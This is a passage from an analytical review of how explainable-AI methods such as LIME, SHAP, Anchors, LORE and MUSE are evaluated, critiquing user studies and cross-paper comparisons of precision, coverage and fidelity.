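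*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) collects several versions of this argument. An odd explanation may come from a bad model or a bad explainer, and people can't tell which by inspecting it. The paper also describes work by Adebayo and colleagues on heatmaps that highlight the important parts of an image. Some of these heatmaps look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the classifier. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird highlighted may still take it as the reason for the label "bird".

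Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing an explanation by scrambling the model's internal parameters and explaining the model again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on what the model learned. An explanation that changes may still be wrong, so the check can only rule explanations out.

### How many papers stop at examples

Nauta and colleagues read 312 papers that introduced an explainer at twelve leading computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 33 percent relied on examples alone, 58 percent included a quantitative evaluation, and 22 percent included a study with people. Only 23 percent of those studies used experts in the relevant field, which is about 5 percent of all the papers. The share of papers that relied on examples alone fell over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20 percent. These figures may slightly understate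 the amount of testing, because the review did not cover appendices.

A newer count, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), is much lower. The researchers found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database, of which 253 had a title or abstract with a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7 percent of the 18,254, had tested an explainer with people.

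The 0.7 percent is best read as a minimum. The search looked for words such as "human" or "user" next to words such as "experiment", "test" or "interview", but not "study", so the researchers would not have read a paper whose abstract mentions only a "user study", as the Anchors abstract does. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7 percent. Nauta and colleagues' figure is about thirty times as high, but they counted only papers that introduce a method, at selective conferences, while the larger collection behind the 0.7 percent presumably includes many papers that just apply an existing explainer.

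Suh and colleagues found that 13 of the 128 papers that tested with people didn't report the number of participants. In many of the 128, researchers asked participants only whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors.

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) cites a review in which 97 percent of recent papers stated that explanations serve users, but most did not include a user study. The papers that introduced LIME, SHAP, Anchors, IDS and MUSE are unusual because they all report tests with people.

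### LIME and flawed classifiers

All three of LIME's studies used models with a known flaw. In one, people chose between two classifiers for telling posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One was trained on the original newsgroup posts, including misleading words such as "Posting", and the other on a version from which the researchers had removed many of those words. The flawed classifier was more accurate on held-out newsgroup posts (94.0 percent against 88.6) but less accurate on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects (57.3 percent against 69.0).

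Ribeiro and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant saw side-by-side explanations from both classifiers for six posts, with up to six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The researchers compared LIME with the greedy method from their simulated experiments, and a varied selection of posts with a random one, using 100 participants for each combination. Participants were good at identifying the better classifier in every case, and did best with LIME and the varied selection.

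The task is realistic, and the usual accuracy score would have given the wrong answer. But every participant saw some kind of explanation, so it's unclear how many would have chosen correctly from the posts and predictions alone.

In another study, ten participants tried to repair the flawed classifier. Each read ten LIME explanations and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained it without those words, once for each participant, and showed each new version to five more people. A third round brought the number of classifiers to 250. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the participants had never seen those pages and had no training in machine learning. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average.

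With the varied selection of posts, participants removed an average of 200 words over the three rounds, and at least half of the participants agreed on 174 of these. With a random selection, they removed 157, and the classifiers improved less. This is good evidence that the explanations contained usable information. The evidence would be stronger if another group had removed words without seeing explanations, because some headers and names are easy to spot in the posts themselves.

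In the best-known of the three studies, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever a photograph contained snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. The students answered questions about the classifier, then saw LIME's explanations for the same photographs and answered again.

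| Answer | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large for such a small group, though there was no control group that only looked at the photographs twice. The result for snow is more convincing than the result for trust. Lower trust was the right response to a bad classifier, but an explainer that made people distrust every model would have produced the same drop. Testing a sound classifier as well would have shown whether the explanations help people tell the two apart.

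### SHAP and people's sense of credit

Lundberg and Lee tested whether SHAP's weights match the way people assign credit. They described simple situations to people on Mechanical Turk and asked them to divide the result among its causes. Thirty people were asked to divide a patient's sickness score between fever and cough. SHAP gives each symptom a weight of 1 when the patient has both.

Another 52 people read a story about three men who together earn a dollar for each question the best of them gets right. The men answer five, four and zero questions correctly, so they earn $5. Their Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Either of the first two men could have earned the first four dollars alone, so they split these equally, and the fifth dollar goes to the first man.

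The participants' answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. However, Lundberg and Lee compared the methods with the most common answer in each group, which can come from a minority if people disagree. The participants also never saw a SHAP explanation, and unlike people who need an explainer, they already knew exactly how the score or the payment worked. The study supports Shapley values as a natural way to divide credit, but it doesn't test whether SHAP helps anyone understand a model.

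### Anchors and predicting the black box

In the Anchors study, Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course to predict a black box's output. For the adult and rcdv data, the students first browsed ten predictions without explanations and then predicted the model's output for ten new cases. They repeated the prediction task after seeing one explanation and again after seeing two. Each student used LIME for one dataset and anchors for the other. For two photographs, the students predicted how a model would answer 20 questions, both before and after they saw explanations.

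The researchers told the students to predict only when they were very confident and to answer "I don't know" otherwise. Coverage and precision in the table describe the students' answers, not the rules.

| Data | Explanations seen | Precision (%) | Coverage (%) | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 54.8 | 79.6 | 29.8 |
| Adult | One LIME | 68.3 | 89.2 | 28.5 |
| Adult | One anchor | 100.0 | 43.1 | 13.0 |
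| Adult | Two LIME | 89.9 | 78.5 | 37.8 |
| Adult | Two anchors | 87.4 | 62.3 | 10.5 |
| Rcdv | None | 83.1 | 63.5 | 35.7 |
| Rcdv | One LIME | 98.1 | 55.4 | 24.6 |
| Rcdv | One anchor | 97.8 | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| Rcdv | Two LIME | 72.9 | 63.1 | 24.4 |
| Rcdv | Two anchors | 95.8 | 45.4 | 19.2 |
| First photograph | None | 61.5 | 39.8 | 18.7 |
| First photograph | LIME | 57.5 | 71.5 | 8.6 |
| First photograph | Anchors | 93.0 | 31.9 | 5.4 |
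| Second photograph | None | 68.4 | 30.8 | 13.9 |
| Second photograph | LIME | 76.3 | 54.2 | 11.1 |
| Second photograph | Anchors | 98.9 | 27.3 | 3.7 |

Anchors gave higher precision in four of the six direct comparisons, often by a wide margin. For the first photograph, students predicted nearly twice as often with LIME as without an explanation, but were slightly less accurate. This supports the researchers' argument that people apply feature weights to cases where the weights don't hold.

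The other two comparisons narrowly favour LIME. After two explanations on the adult data, precision was 89.9 percent with LIME and 87.4 percent with anchors. The coverage figures fit groups of 13 students with ten cases each, so the precisions come from about 102 predictions with LIME and 81 with anchors. The 2.5-point gap amounts to about two predictions and could easily be chance. With anchors, precision fell from 100 to 87.4 percent while coverage rose, perhaps because the students had begun to generalise beyond the rules they had seen.

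Precision alone also favors anchors, because the students who used them abstained more often. Multiplying precision by coverage gives a rough share of all cases that students predicted correctly, and this share is higher for LIME in all six comparisons. With two explanations on the adult data, students using LIME got about 71 percent of all cases right and 8 percent wrong, while those using anchors got 54 percent right and 8 percent wrong. On rcdv, the figures were 46 percent right and 17 percent wrong for LIME, against 43 and 2 percent for anchors. LIME is clearly better on the adult figures and anchors on the rcdv figures. For most of the other comparisons, the choice depends on how much worse a wrong prediction is than "I don't know".

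Students were faster with anchors in every comparison. If the average times include cases where students abstained, part of the reason may be that it takes little time to see that a rule doesn't apply.

In a poll afterwards, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors, and 24 thought anchors made them more precise. The other two thought they were more precise with LIME but had been more precise with anchors, so people's opinion of an explanation does not always match how well they use it.

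### IDS, MUSE and reading rules correctly

The IDS paper reports a test of whether people could read the rules correctly. Forty-seven students on a data-mining course at Stanford each received either an IDS decision set or a Bayesian decision list, both learned from the medical records. Each student answered ten true-or-false questions, which typically gave a few facts about a patient and asked whether the student could be absolutely sure that the patient had a certain disease. Each student also wrote two plain-language descriptions of which patients have a given disease according to the rules.

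| Task | Measure | IDS | Bayesian decision list |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | Correct answers | 97% | 82% |
| True or false | Seconds per question | 28 | 36 |
| Description | Correct answers | 81% | 17% |
| Description | Seconds (correct answers only) | 113 | 397 |
| Description | Words (correct answers only) | 31 | 121 |

The gap in the descriptions is very large. Two evaluators marked the descriptions, and the researchers dropped those they disagreed on, leaving about 84 of the 94. If half of these came from the decision-list group, only about seven of that group's descriptions were correct. The averages of 397 seconds and 121 words therefore come from very few answers.

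The tasks also suit decision sets. Many mistakes with decision lists came from overlooking earlier rules, and the study didn't test the easier task of finding the prediction for one fully described patient. Students also made errors with decision sets, often describing only one rule when several led to the same disease, or leaving out a predicate.

The MUSE study used similar questions about a neural network that predicts depression. Each of 33 participants saw one explanation, from MUSE, IDS or a Bayesian decision list, and answered five questions. In one question, participants read a patient's sex and age, then had to say whether the explanation guaranteed the label "healthy" and, if not, what else had to be true. Another 11 people answered the same questions with a MUSE explanation organised around the features in each question.

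| Explanation | Correct answers (%) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 94.5 | 160.1 |
| IDS | 89.2 | 231.1 |
| Bayesian decision list | 83.7 | 368.5 |
| MUSE, customised | 98.3 | 78.3 |

If the 33 participants were split evenly, each group gave 55 answers, and MUSE's lead over IDS in accuracy was about three answers. The differences in time are larger. Customising the explanation halved the time, but the researchers had already chosen the right features for each question, which real users would have to do themselves.

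The researchers abandoned a comparison with LIME at the planning stage because a few test subjects found such questions almost impossible to answer from LIME's weights. They couldn't tell where the weights applied. The researchers instead showed 12 people explanations from LIME and MUSE and asked which they would rather use for these questions. All 12 chose MUSE, which is unsurprising because the questions were about rules and only MUSE supplied any.

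### Why the accuracies don't transfer

These studies all ask whether explanations help people, but they count different answers as correct.

| Study | Participants | Task | Answers checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, two classifiers | 100 per combination | Choose the better classifier | Accuracy on web pages |
| LIME, word removal | 10 at first, then five per new classifier | Remove misleading words | Accuracy on web pages after retraining |
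| LIME, wolves | 27 graduate students | Judge a classifier and say what it uses | The flaw planted by the researchers |
| SHAP | 30 and 52 | Divide credit for a known result | Nothing; the answers were the standard for SHAP |
| Anchors | 26 students | Predict a model's output, or abstain | The black box's predictions |
| IDS | 47 students | Answer questions about rules and describe a class | The rules themselves |
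| MUSE | 33 and 11 | Answer questions about rules | The rules themselves |
| MUSE and LIME | 12 | State a preference | Nothing |

A loan officer who understood the invented loan rule perfectly would get a different score on each kind of test. On questions like those for IDS and MUSE, she would score 100 percent, because the answers come from the rule. In a test like the one for Anchors, her precision would be 96 percent and her coverage 25 percent. If she had to answer for every applicant and used MUSE's fallback, she would match the black box on 63 percent of them. The rule would not help her notice that the black box wrongly predicts repayment for at least four of the covered applicants.

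Testing how well people can read an explanation therefore doesn't measure its fidelity. People could score 100 percent on a clear rule set that described the black box badly, and end up confident but misinformed about how the black box behaves.

Accuracies can't be compared even between the two studies of reading, which both included IDS and Bayesian decision lists. IDS scored 97 percent in 2016 and 89.2 percent in 2019, while the decision lists went from 82 to 83.7 percent. Average times rose from about half a minute to several minutes. The two studies used different medical data, rules and questions. Scores can be used to rank the explanations within each study, but MUSE's 94.5 percent shouldn't be ranked below the 97 percent that IDS scored in 2016.

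### Rules and weights in newer studies

In *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) compared rules with feature weights in a study of 42 people recruited online. They explained a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, and chose four methods to give each form of explanation a local and a global version. The global explanations came from two surrogates, a logistic regression and a decision tree. They class Anchors as a "cohort" method, between local and global, because a rule covers a group of cases.

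The researchers measured how long participants took to decide whether reviews were positive or negative, with and without an explanation. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how satisfied they were with the four explanations of one review. For another review, they chose the explanation they trusted most, which gave 39 valid choices.

| Method | Form | Scope | Average satisfaction | Trusted most |
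|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights | Local | 2.55 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | Weights | Global | 3.04 | 27 |
| Anchors | Rule | Local | 2.62 | 1 |
| Decision tree | Rules | Global | 2.96 | 9 |

Anchors shortened response times most, and responses were faster with rules than with weights. Yet only one person trusted the anchor most. Satisfaction varied more with scope than with form. It averaged about 2.8 for both weights and rules, but 3.0 for global explanations and 2.6 for local ones.

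The response times are weak evidence that the hints are useful. Anyone can tell whether a film review is favourable without help. Cesarini and colleagues also report how quickly people answered but not how accurately, and a hint can make people faster without making them more accurate. The decision tree's hint stated which answer to choose if a rule applied, whereas the hints from Anchors and the logistic regression were words to consider.

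The trust results have the same weakness as visual inspection. Participants said they chose an explanation because its words were "really related to the movie" or because it sounded like a review. Those reasons make an explanation plausible, but they would apply equally to one that misrepresented the classifier. Nauta and colleagues describe a related objection that user studies in general favour simple explanations close to what people expect over ones that reflect the model more accurately.

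Bin Rawshan and colleagues' 2026 experiment tests understanding better, because participants had to predict the model's output. Recalling the explanation from memory lowered accuracy with rules but not with weights, so which of the two ranks higher may depend on whether readers can still see the explanation.

Preferences can also depend on who is asked. Stefanowski describes a survey with 148 responses, in which people chose the best explanations of how a neural network recognised animals in photographs. The explanations were highlighted images from three methods, which the researchers redrew in one style after the original formats confused people in a pilot test. ProtoPNet scored highest overall with 1,045 points, followed by ACE with 763 and RISE with 643. People with experience of explainers preferred ProtoPNet, but those without it preferred ACE. Respondents' choices often matched the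 features they expected to matter, such as a tiger's stripes or an elephant's trunk.

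## Comparisons of several explainers on the same data

The scores for Anchors and LORE are hard to compare from their papers alone. Both methods explain a single prediction with one rule, and both papers measure precision and coverage on the adult census data, but the two experiments differ in almost everything else that affects those scores.

### Anchors and LORE on the adult data

| | Anchors paper | LORE paper |
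|---|---|---|
| Training data | Balanced classes | No balancing described |
| Black boxes | Logistic regression, 400 boosted trees, a small neural network | Support vector machine, random forest of 100 trees, neural network |
| Numerical features | Fixed ranges, set beforehand | Thresholds chosen by LORE's tree |
| Cases explained | A validation set | The test set |
| Inputs for precision | Real test cases | Artificial neighbours |
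| Inputs for coverage | Real test cases | Real test cases |

Coverage depends on class balance, although it seems the safer of the two measures because both papers count it on real people. About 24 percent of the people in the adult data earn over $50,000, according to *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*. The invented loan rule covers 40 percent of the applicants for whom the black box predicts repayment and 2.5 percent of the others. If a rule for high incomes had the same two rates and the black box predicted a high income for 24 percent of the test cases, the rule would have a coverage of 11.5 percent and a precision of 83 percent. If the black box predicted a high income for half of them, coverage would be 21 percent and precision would be 94 percent.

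Coverage also depends on the black box. On the adult dataset, anchors covered more people for logistic regression than for the neural network. The two papers have only one model type in common, the neural network, and their networks differ.

Precision is even harder to compare, because Guidotti and colleagues measure it on the artificial neighbours that LORE generates, about half of which get the opposite decision by design. A rule could easily have high precision on those neighbours and low precision on real people, or the reverse.

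The method of averaging can also change a score. Suppose an explainer produces the loan rule, which is right for 24 of the 25 applicants it covers (96 percent), and a second rule that is right for 3 of 5 others (60 percent). The average of the two precisions is 78 percent, but pooling the 30 applicants gives 27 right, or 90 percent. The Anchors paper averages over explanations, while papers that score a whole set of rules at once effectively pool the cases.

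Two studies that both use the "adult" census dataset may not use the same columns. The original file includes fnlwgt, a statistical weight for how many US residents each record represents. Vilone and Longo (2021), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, removed this column because it isn't a valid predictor of income. Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2021), in *Conclusive Local Interpretation Rules for Random Forests*, kept it, and one of their explanations of a high income requires a weight between about 108,000 and 380,000, a condition that no explainer could produce on Vilone and Longo's version.

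The 2024 tree-ensemble paper uses both adult, which has 48,842 people and 12 features, and a larger dataset with the same prediction task, "census", which has 299,285 people and 40 features. Only 6 percent of the people in census earn over $50,000. The paper's rules for a random forest agreed with the forest on 87 percent of adult cases and 97 percent of census cases, but the F1 for the same predictions was 0.42 on adult and 0.07 on census. A reader who mixed up the two datasets could reach opposite conclusions depending on which score they looked at.

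### The bail data in the IDS and MUSE papers

The bail scores in the IDS and MUSE papers use different reference labels, and the IDS paper has four possible outcomes while the MUSE paper has two.

Fewer outcomes make a task easier. Suppose a rule set chooses among four outcomes and gets 55 of 100 defendants right, and for another 20 it predicts the wrong kind of misconduct. If a second paper merges all kinds of misconduct into one class, the same rules get 75 right. The AUROC of 0.70 for IDS on bail therefore can't be compared with any fidelity score for MUSE. Lakkaraju and colleagues provide better evidence in the MUSE paper, where they ran both methods on the same labels.

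### Six studies that ran explainers together

Running several explainers on the same models avoids many of these problems, but most studies that do this come from people who built one of the explainers. Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE with LIME and Anchors, Mollas and colleagues tested their LionForests, which explains random forests, and Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE. Bobek and Nalepa (2023), in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, tested a method that fits a decision tree mostly to real cases near the input and prefers to split on features with high SHAP weights. The method in the tree-ensemble paper selects rules from an ensemble's trees by answer set programming, in which a user writes logical constraints and a solver finds the rules that satisfy them. Only Vilone and Longo compared methods that other people had built, with none of their own.

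| Study | Data and black boxes | Methods | Scores | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidotti and colleagues | Adult, compas, german; support vector machines, random forests, neural networks | LORE (own), LIME, Anchors | Agreement on the explained input; precision on neighbours; coverage on test cases; stability | LORE ahead of LIME in six of nine settings; similar precision to Anchors, with higher coverage |
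| Vilone and Longo | 15 datasets, including adult; neural networks | C4.5Rule-PANE, REFNE, RxREN, RxNCM, TREPAN | Eight measures of global rule sets, including fidelity and number of rules | No method best overall |
| Mollas and colleagues | Six classification tasks, including adult, and three regression tasks; random forests | LionForests (own), Anchors, CHIRPS, DefragTrees, two surrogate trees | Rule length, coverage and precision on sampled cases | LionForests: 100% precision at 1.26% coverage |
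| Bobek and Nalepa | 57 real datasets, without adult, plus artificial ones | LUX (own), LORE, EXPLAN, Anchors | Average ranks; fidelity is F1, or 0 if there is no explanation | LUX first on fidelity; LUX, Anchors and LORE almost tied on coverage |
| *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* | 14 datasets, including adult; decision trees, random forests, LightGBM | Answer set programming (own), RuleFit, RIPPER; Anchors for single predictions | Fidelity of global rules; precision and coverage of local ones | RuleFit usually more faithful, with far more rules; coverage ranking against Anchors varies with the black box |
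| Müller and colleagues | 14 datasets; 50 neural networks for each | CFIRE (own), CEGA, Anchors | Precision and F1 against the black box on test data | CFIRE ahead of Anchors on 13 datasets with equal numbers of rules, behind on eight when Anchors has no limit |

Five of the studies test a method of their own, and in four of them that method comes first on the measure the paper emphasises. The exception is the tree-ensemble paper, which reports that RuleFit matched the black box better. Müller and colleagues also reported the comparison in which their method lost. The pattern may arise because people rarely publish a method that loses, so it doesn't prove unfair testing. But researchers also know their own method's settings best, and they choose the measures.

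In three of the studies, larger rule sets reproduced the black box better. On the adult dataset, RuleFit agreed with the random forest on 94 percent of cases using about 358 terms, while the answer-set method agreed on 87 percent with one or two rules. C4.5Rule-PANE had the highest fidelity in Vilone and Longo's study and by far the largest rule sets. In the CFIRE study, Anchors overtook CFIRE on most datasets once there was no limit on how many rules Anchors could use. Fidelity scores are therefore a poor basis for choosing a method unless the number of rules is reported with them.

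### LORE against LIME and Anchors

Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE with LIME using the hit score, which measures whether the surrogate model agrees with the black box on the explained input. The score suits both methods because LORE's tree and LIME's linear model can each predict a class for one input.

| Black box | German, LORE | German, LIME | Compas, LORE | Compas, LIME | Adult, LORE | Adult, LIME |
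|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.925 | 0.880 | 0.941 | 0.826 | 0.901 | 0.824 |
| Neural network | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.902 | 0.918 | 0.998 |
| Support vector machine | 1.000 | 0.966 | 0.997 | 0.900 | 0.985 | 0.987 |

LORE scores better than LIME on compas and for random forests, but LIME leads in two of the three adult comparisons, so the results only partly support the paper's conclusion that LORE "definitely outperforms" LIME. For the neural network, the predictions of LORE's tree differed from the black box's for about 8% of people, compared with about 0.2% for LIME's linear model. LIME had some advantage because the researchers tried between two and ten features and kept the number that scored best.

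The paper also reports higher fidelity for LORE, but hit is again the better evidence, because the paper presumably measures each method's fidelity on that method's own neighbours.

LORE had similar average precision to Anchors and consistently higher coverage. It was also more stable, as measured by how much the features in its rules overlapped when each input was explained ten times, where 1 means identical features. For the neural network on the adult dataset, LORE scored 0.81 and Anchors 0.65. For the support vector machine on the german dataset, LORE scored 0.82 and Anchors 0.32.

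Bobek and Nalepa measured stability in the same way and got the opposite ranking. Anchors was more stable than LORE on 33 of their 46 artificial datasets, LORE was more stable on 12, and they tied on one. The number of features may explain part of the difference, since these datasets have between 4 and 49 features and some have many more than those in the LORE paper. It can't be the whole reason, because Anchors also led on 12 of the 17 datasets with 20 features or fewer. The LORE paper's use of real data with many categorical features may matter more.

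LORE's advantage on coverage also disappears in the LUX study. The study ranked four methods, with 4 as the best rank, and on coverage Anchors averaged 2.93 and LORE 2.89. LORE still clearly led Anchors on fidelity, with an average rank of 2.54 against 1.58.

### Reading the LUX rankings

Ranks make it easy to summarise results from 57 datasets, but they don't show how large the differences are. LUX had an average rank of 3.40 on fidelity, well above LORE's 2.54, but their underlying F1 scores were within 0.02 of each other on more than half of the datasets. On banknote data, for instance, LUX scored 1.00 and LORE 0.99.

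Missing explanations had a larger effect. Bobek and Nalepa gave a fidelity of zero wherever a method produced no explanation. Anchors averaged 0.53 on their credit-approval data, with a standard deviation of 0.48. That is almost the largest deviation possible for this average, so nearly every explanation must have scored close to 0 or close to 1. If the zeros are mostly missing rules, Anchors often produced no rule on this dataset, but the rules it did produce were seldom wrong. The average would be useful to a bank that has to give every applicant a reason, but a researcher checking whether the rules are correct would need missing and wrong rules reported separately.

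Some of the published figures also look like values filled in after a run failed, not measurements. On four datasets (kc1, pc1, pc3 and pc4), LORE and EXPLAN both have a fidelity of exactly 0.80 with a standard deviation of zero. The paper's tables for two other measures also show the same few values, with no variation, on these four datasets. The suspect figures favour LUX, which had a fidelity between 0.85 and 0.91 on these datasets, but four datasets out of 57 can't account for its overall lead.

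Another of Bobek and Nalepa's measures, the count of "phantom branches", favours LUX by design. These are paths in a surrogate tree that no real test case follows. LUX trains mostly on real cases, and its trees had no phantom branches on most of the artificial datasets. LORE trains on generated neighbours, and the share of phantom branches in its trees rose from 10 percent with four features to about 28 percent with 49. This is a weakness of LORE, since a counterfactual rule from such a branch may not describe any real case. But LUX was designed to avoid these branches, so the result is stronger evidence that LUX works as intended than that it explains black boxes better in general.

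### A precision of 100 percent

LionForests gets its precision from the way a random forest votes. Suppose that a forest has 100 trees and that 89 of them vote for a high income. Only 51 votes are needed for a majority. LionForests keeps at least 51 of the 89 trees, preferring trees that use the same few features, and finds the range of each feature within which all the kept trees would vote the same way. As long as an input stays inside those ranges, the majority holds and the prediction can't change. (The forests in the experiments average probabilities instead of counting votes, so LionForests adds a condition on the average.)

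The resulting ranges can be very narrow. For one person in the adult data, LionForests reduced a rule with 11 conditions to four: the person is married, is aged between 31.5 and 49.5, has a census weight in the range mentioned above, and has a capital gain between 5,119 and 5,316.50, which hardly anyone else has.

Mollas and colleagues compared LionForests with Anchors, with two methods that extract rules from tree ensembles, and with a global and a local surrogate tree. Coverage and length figures are averaged over all the tasks a method could handle, and precision figures are for classification.

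| Method | Average rule length | Coverage (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionForests | 7.66 | 1.26 | 100 |
| Global surrogate tree | 4.51 | 9.02 | 96.39 |
| DefragTrees | 6.79 | 99.59 | 75.37 |
| Local surrogate tree | 2.93 | 24.96 | 74.13 |
| CHIRPS | 2.53 | 29.52 | 54.86 |
| Anchors | 3.49 | 14.79 | 42.74 |

LionForests' rules covered none of the test cases on adult and glass, two of the six classification datasets. Its average precision of 100 percent must leave these two out, because counting them as zero would reduce it to 67 percent. The perfect score is therefore based on four datasets, where it mostly confirms what the method guarantees by construction. The global surrogate tree looks like a better compromise, with 96 percent precision, seven times the coverage of LionForests and shorter rules.

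The average precision of 43 percent for Anchors is much stranger, because its own paper reported about 96 percent on adult. Part of the gap could come from the reference label, since Mollas and colleagues don't specify whether they compared the rules with the forest's predictions or with the true classes. More of it could come from the small samples, which had at most 100 cases, and only about 21 for glass. Many anchors would cover none of the other cases in the sample. If half of the anchors covered no other cases and counted as zero, and the rest were right 85 percent of the time, the average would be 42.5 percent. Mollas and colleagues don't report how they scored such rules, so this is a guess, but I would not take 43 percent as the typical precision of an anchor.

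Mollas and colleagues argue that their rules are more trustworthy because only theirs are "conclusive", meaning that the prediction can't change while the features in the rule stay within its ranges, whatever values the other features take. They show with examples that each of the other methods lacks this property. For a forged banknote, the anchor was a condition on one feature, and setting another feature to an extreme value changed the forest's prediction. As with the logical tests of anchors, one counterexample doesn't refute a rule that is only claimed to hold 95 percent of the time. Whether the guarantee makes up for a rule applying to only about one case in 80 depends on the reader. Such a rule would suit an applicant who wants to know exactly why the model refused her, but it would hardly help a loan officer predict the next decision.

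### How many rules Anchors may use

Anchors produces one rule per prediction, so comparing it with a global method requires choosing how many rules to combine. Müller and colleagues tested Anchors both with only as many rules as CFIRE used and with rules added until they covered as many of the input cases as possible.

With equal numbers of rules, Anchors had a higher F1 than CFIRE on only one of the 14 datasets, which was about vehicles. With no limit on the number of rules, Anchors had a higher F1 on eight of the 14, using 2.2 times as many rules as CFIRE on average.

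The limit on the number of rules also affects whether Anchors explains every class. Müller and colleagues called an explanation complete if it had at least one rule for each class and was more precise than chance. Anchors failed this test for 564 of the 700 networks with the limit and for 65 without it, while CFIRE failed for 13. The limited comparison alone therefore understates how well Anchors can describe a whole model, because the main obstacle was the number of rules allowed.

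Their precision threshold for Anchors was 0.90 instead of the original 0.95. Even with this lower threshold, the unlimited version reached a precision of 0.90 on unseen test cases for only five of the 14 datasets, and its lowest precision was 0.66. The threshold applies to altered copies of each explained input, whereas these scores measure the precision of the combined rules on unseen cases.

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two explainers even for a single black box. For one network that predicts blood donation, CFIRE had higher precision than a set of anchors (0.933 versus 0.893) but a lower F1 (0.835 versus 0.893). CFIRE's two rules were right more often where they applied, but the five anchors left fewer cases unexplained.

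In the tree-ensemble paper, the faithfulness of the rules also depended on the black box. On a dataset of congressional votes, the rules agreed with a LightGBM model on 93 percent of cases, but with a random forest on only 60 percent. Testing the method on only one of these models would give a misleading idea of how faithful it is on this dataset.

### No winner among five rule extractors

Vilone and Longo scored five methods that extract global rules from neural networks. They used 15 datasets and eight measures: completeness, correctness, fidelity, robustness, number of rules, average rule length, overlap, and the share of classes covered. They did not score LIME, SHAP, Anchors or LORE.

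C4.5Rule-PANE was the most faithful, but its rule sets were the largest. TREPAN produced small sets of non-overlapping rules that covered every case, but it often ignored some classes. RxREN and RxNCM produced the fewest rules, but these overlapped heavily because both methods examine one feature at a time. REFNE did worst on correctness and fidelity. It returned no rules for a chess dataset, partly because it was set to discard rules with fidelity below 50 percent, which removed the few candidates it had found.

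Vilone and Longo used the Friedman test to check whether some methods consistently ranked higher than others. The differences weren't statistically significant for 14 of the 15 datasets. The exception, a dataset on credit-card defaults, gave only weak evidence that REFNE was the worst method.

The five methods may still differ in quality, because the test treated the eight measures as repeated trials of the same comparison. A method that comes first on four measures and last on the other four has an average rank of 3 out of 5, the same as expected by chance. C4.5Rule-PANE is close to this case, with high fidelity but very large rule sets. A test of fidelity alone across the 15 datasets might well have shown one method to be better than the others.

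The study's final test, which combines all the datasets, must also contain an error, because Vilone and Longo report a Friedman statistic of −1,414. The statistic adds up squared differences between average ranks, so it can't be negative. Their conclusion that no method suits every purpose is still sensible, but it rests on the separate tests and the visible trade-offs.

### Judging a new score by old averages

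Vilone and Longo cover so many datasets that readers may be tempted to use their averages as a benchmark. For example, a student who extracts rules from a model trained on new data and gets a fidelity of 0.31 might conclude that this is poor because the averages in the 2021 study are higher.

The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because fidelity depends heavily on the number of classes. In one of the 15 datasets, the task is to identify which of 26 letters an image shows. If the letters are equally common, random guessing would match the network about 4 percent of the time, so a fidelity of 0.31 would be a real achievement. The adult data has only two classes. If they were equally common, guessing would score 0.50, and a student that scored 0.31 could do better by reversing every rule. An average over both kinds of task is therefore not a useful standard for judging a score on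 either.

The black-box models also differ. Vilone and Longo added artificial cases of the rarer classes to their training data and picked the most accurate of five networks for each dataset. A student who used a different model and an imbalanced dataset could not compare their scores directly with Vilone and Longo's.

The student could get a valid comparison by running TREPAN on the new model and data, or by running the new method on one of the 15 datasets with the same network. Even without that comparison, the rules are a poor global explanation. If fidelity is the share of matching predictions, a score of 0.31 means that the rules' predictions differ from the model's in 69 percent of cases.

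### Turning weights into rules

None of these comparisons settles how to score feature weights and rules on one scale. One approach, used by CEGA and CFIRE, is to convert weights from LIME, SHAP or other explainers into rules and score the rules. CEGA can also start from rules, such as anchors.

CEGA looks for groups of up to three features that often have high weights in the same explanations. It then searches the data for values of those features that go with a particular predicted class. CFIRE also starts with groups of features, but it draws boxes around cases with the same predicted class and keeps a small set of boxes that together cover the cases.

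CFIRE would start by listing the features whose weights pass its importance threshold of 0.01. For the loan applicant with weights of 0.40 for income, 0.20 for no past default and 0.05 for age, it would list all three features and then ignore the differences between their weights, so weights of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.40 would give the same list. Converting the weights into a rule also adds information they don't contain. An income limit of 40,000 would have to come from the applicants in the data, and the predicted class from the black box.

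The added information can matter more than the weights. Müller and colleagues ran CEGA and CFIRE on weights from the same three explainers for the same networks. On the blood-donation data, CFIRE averaged an F1 of 0.93 and CEGA 0.09. LIME and SHAP would therefore seem almost useless if judged by CEGA's rules but excellent if judged by CFIRE's.

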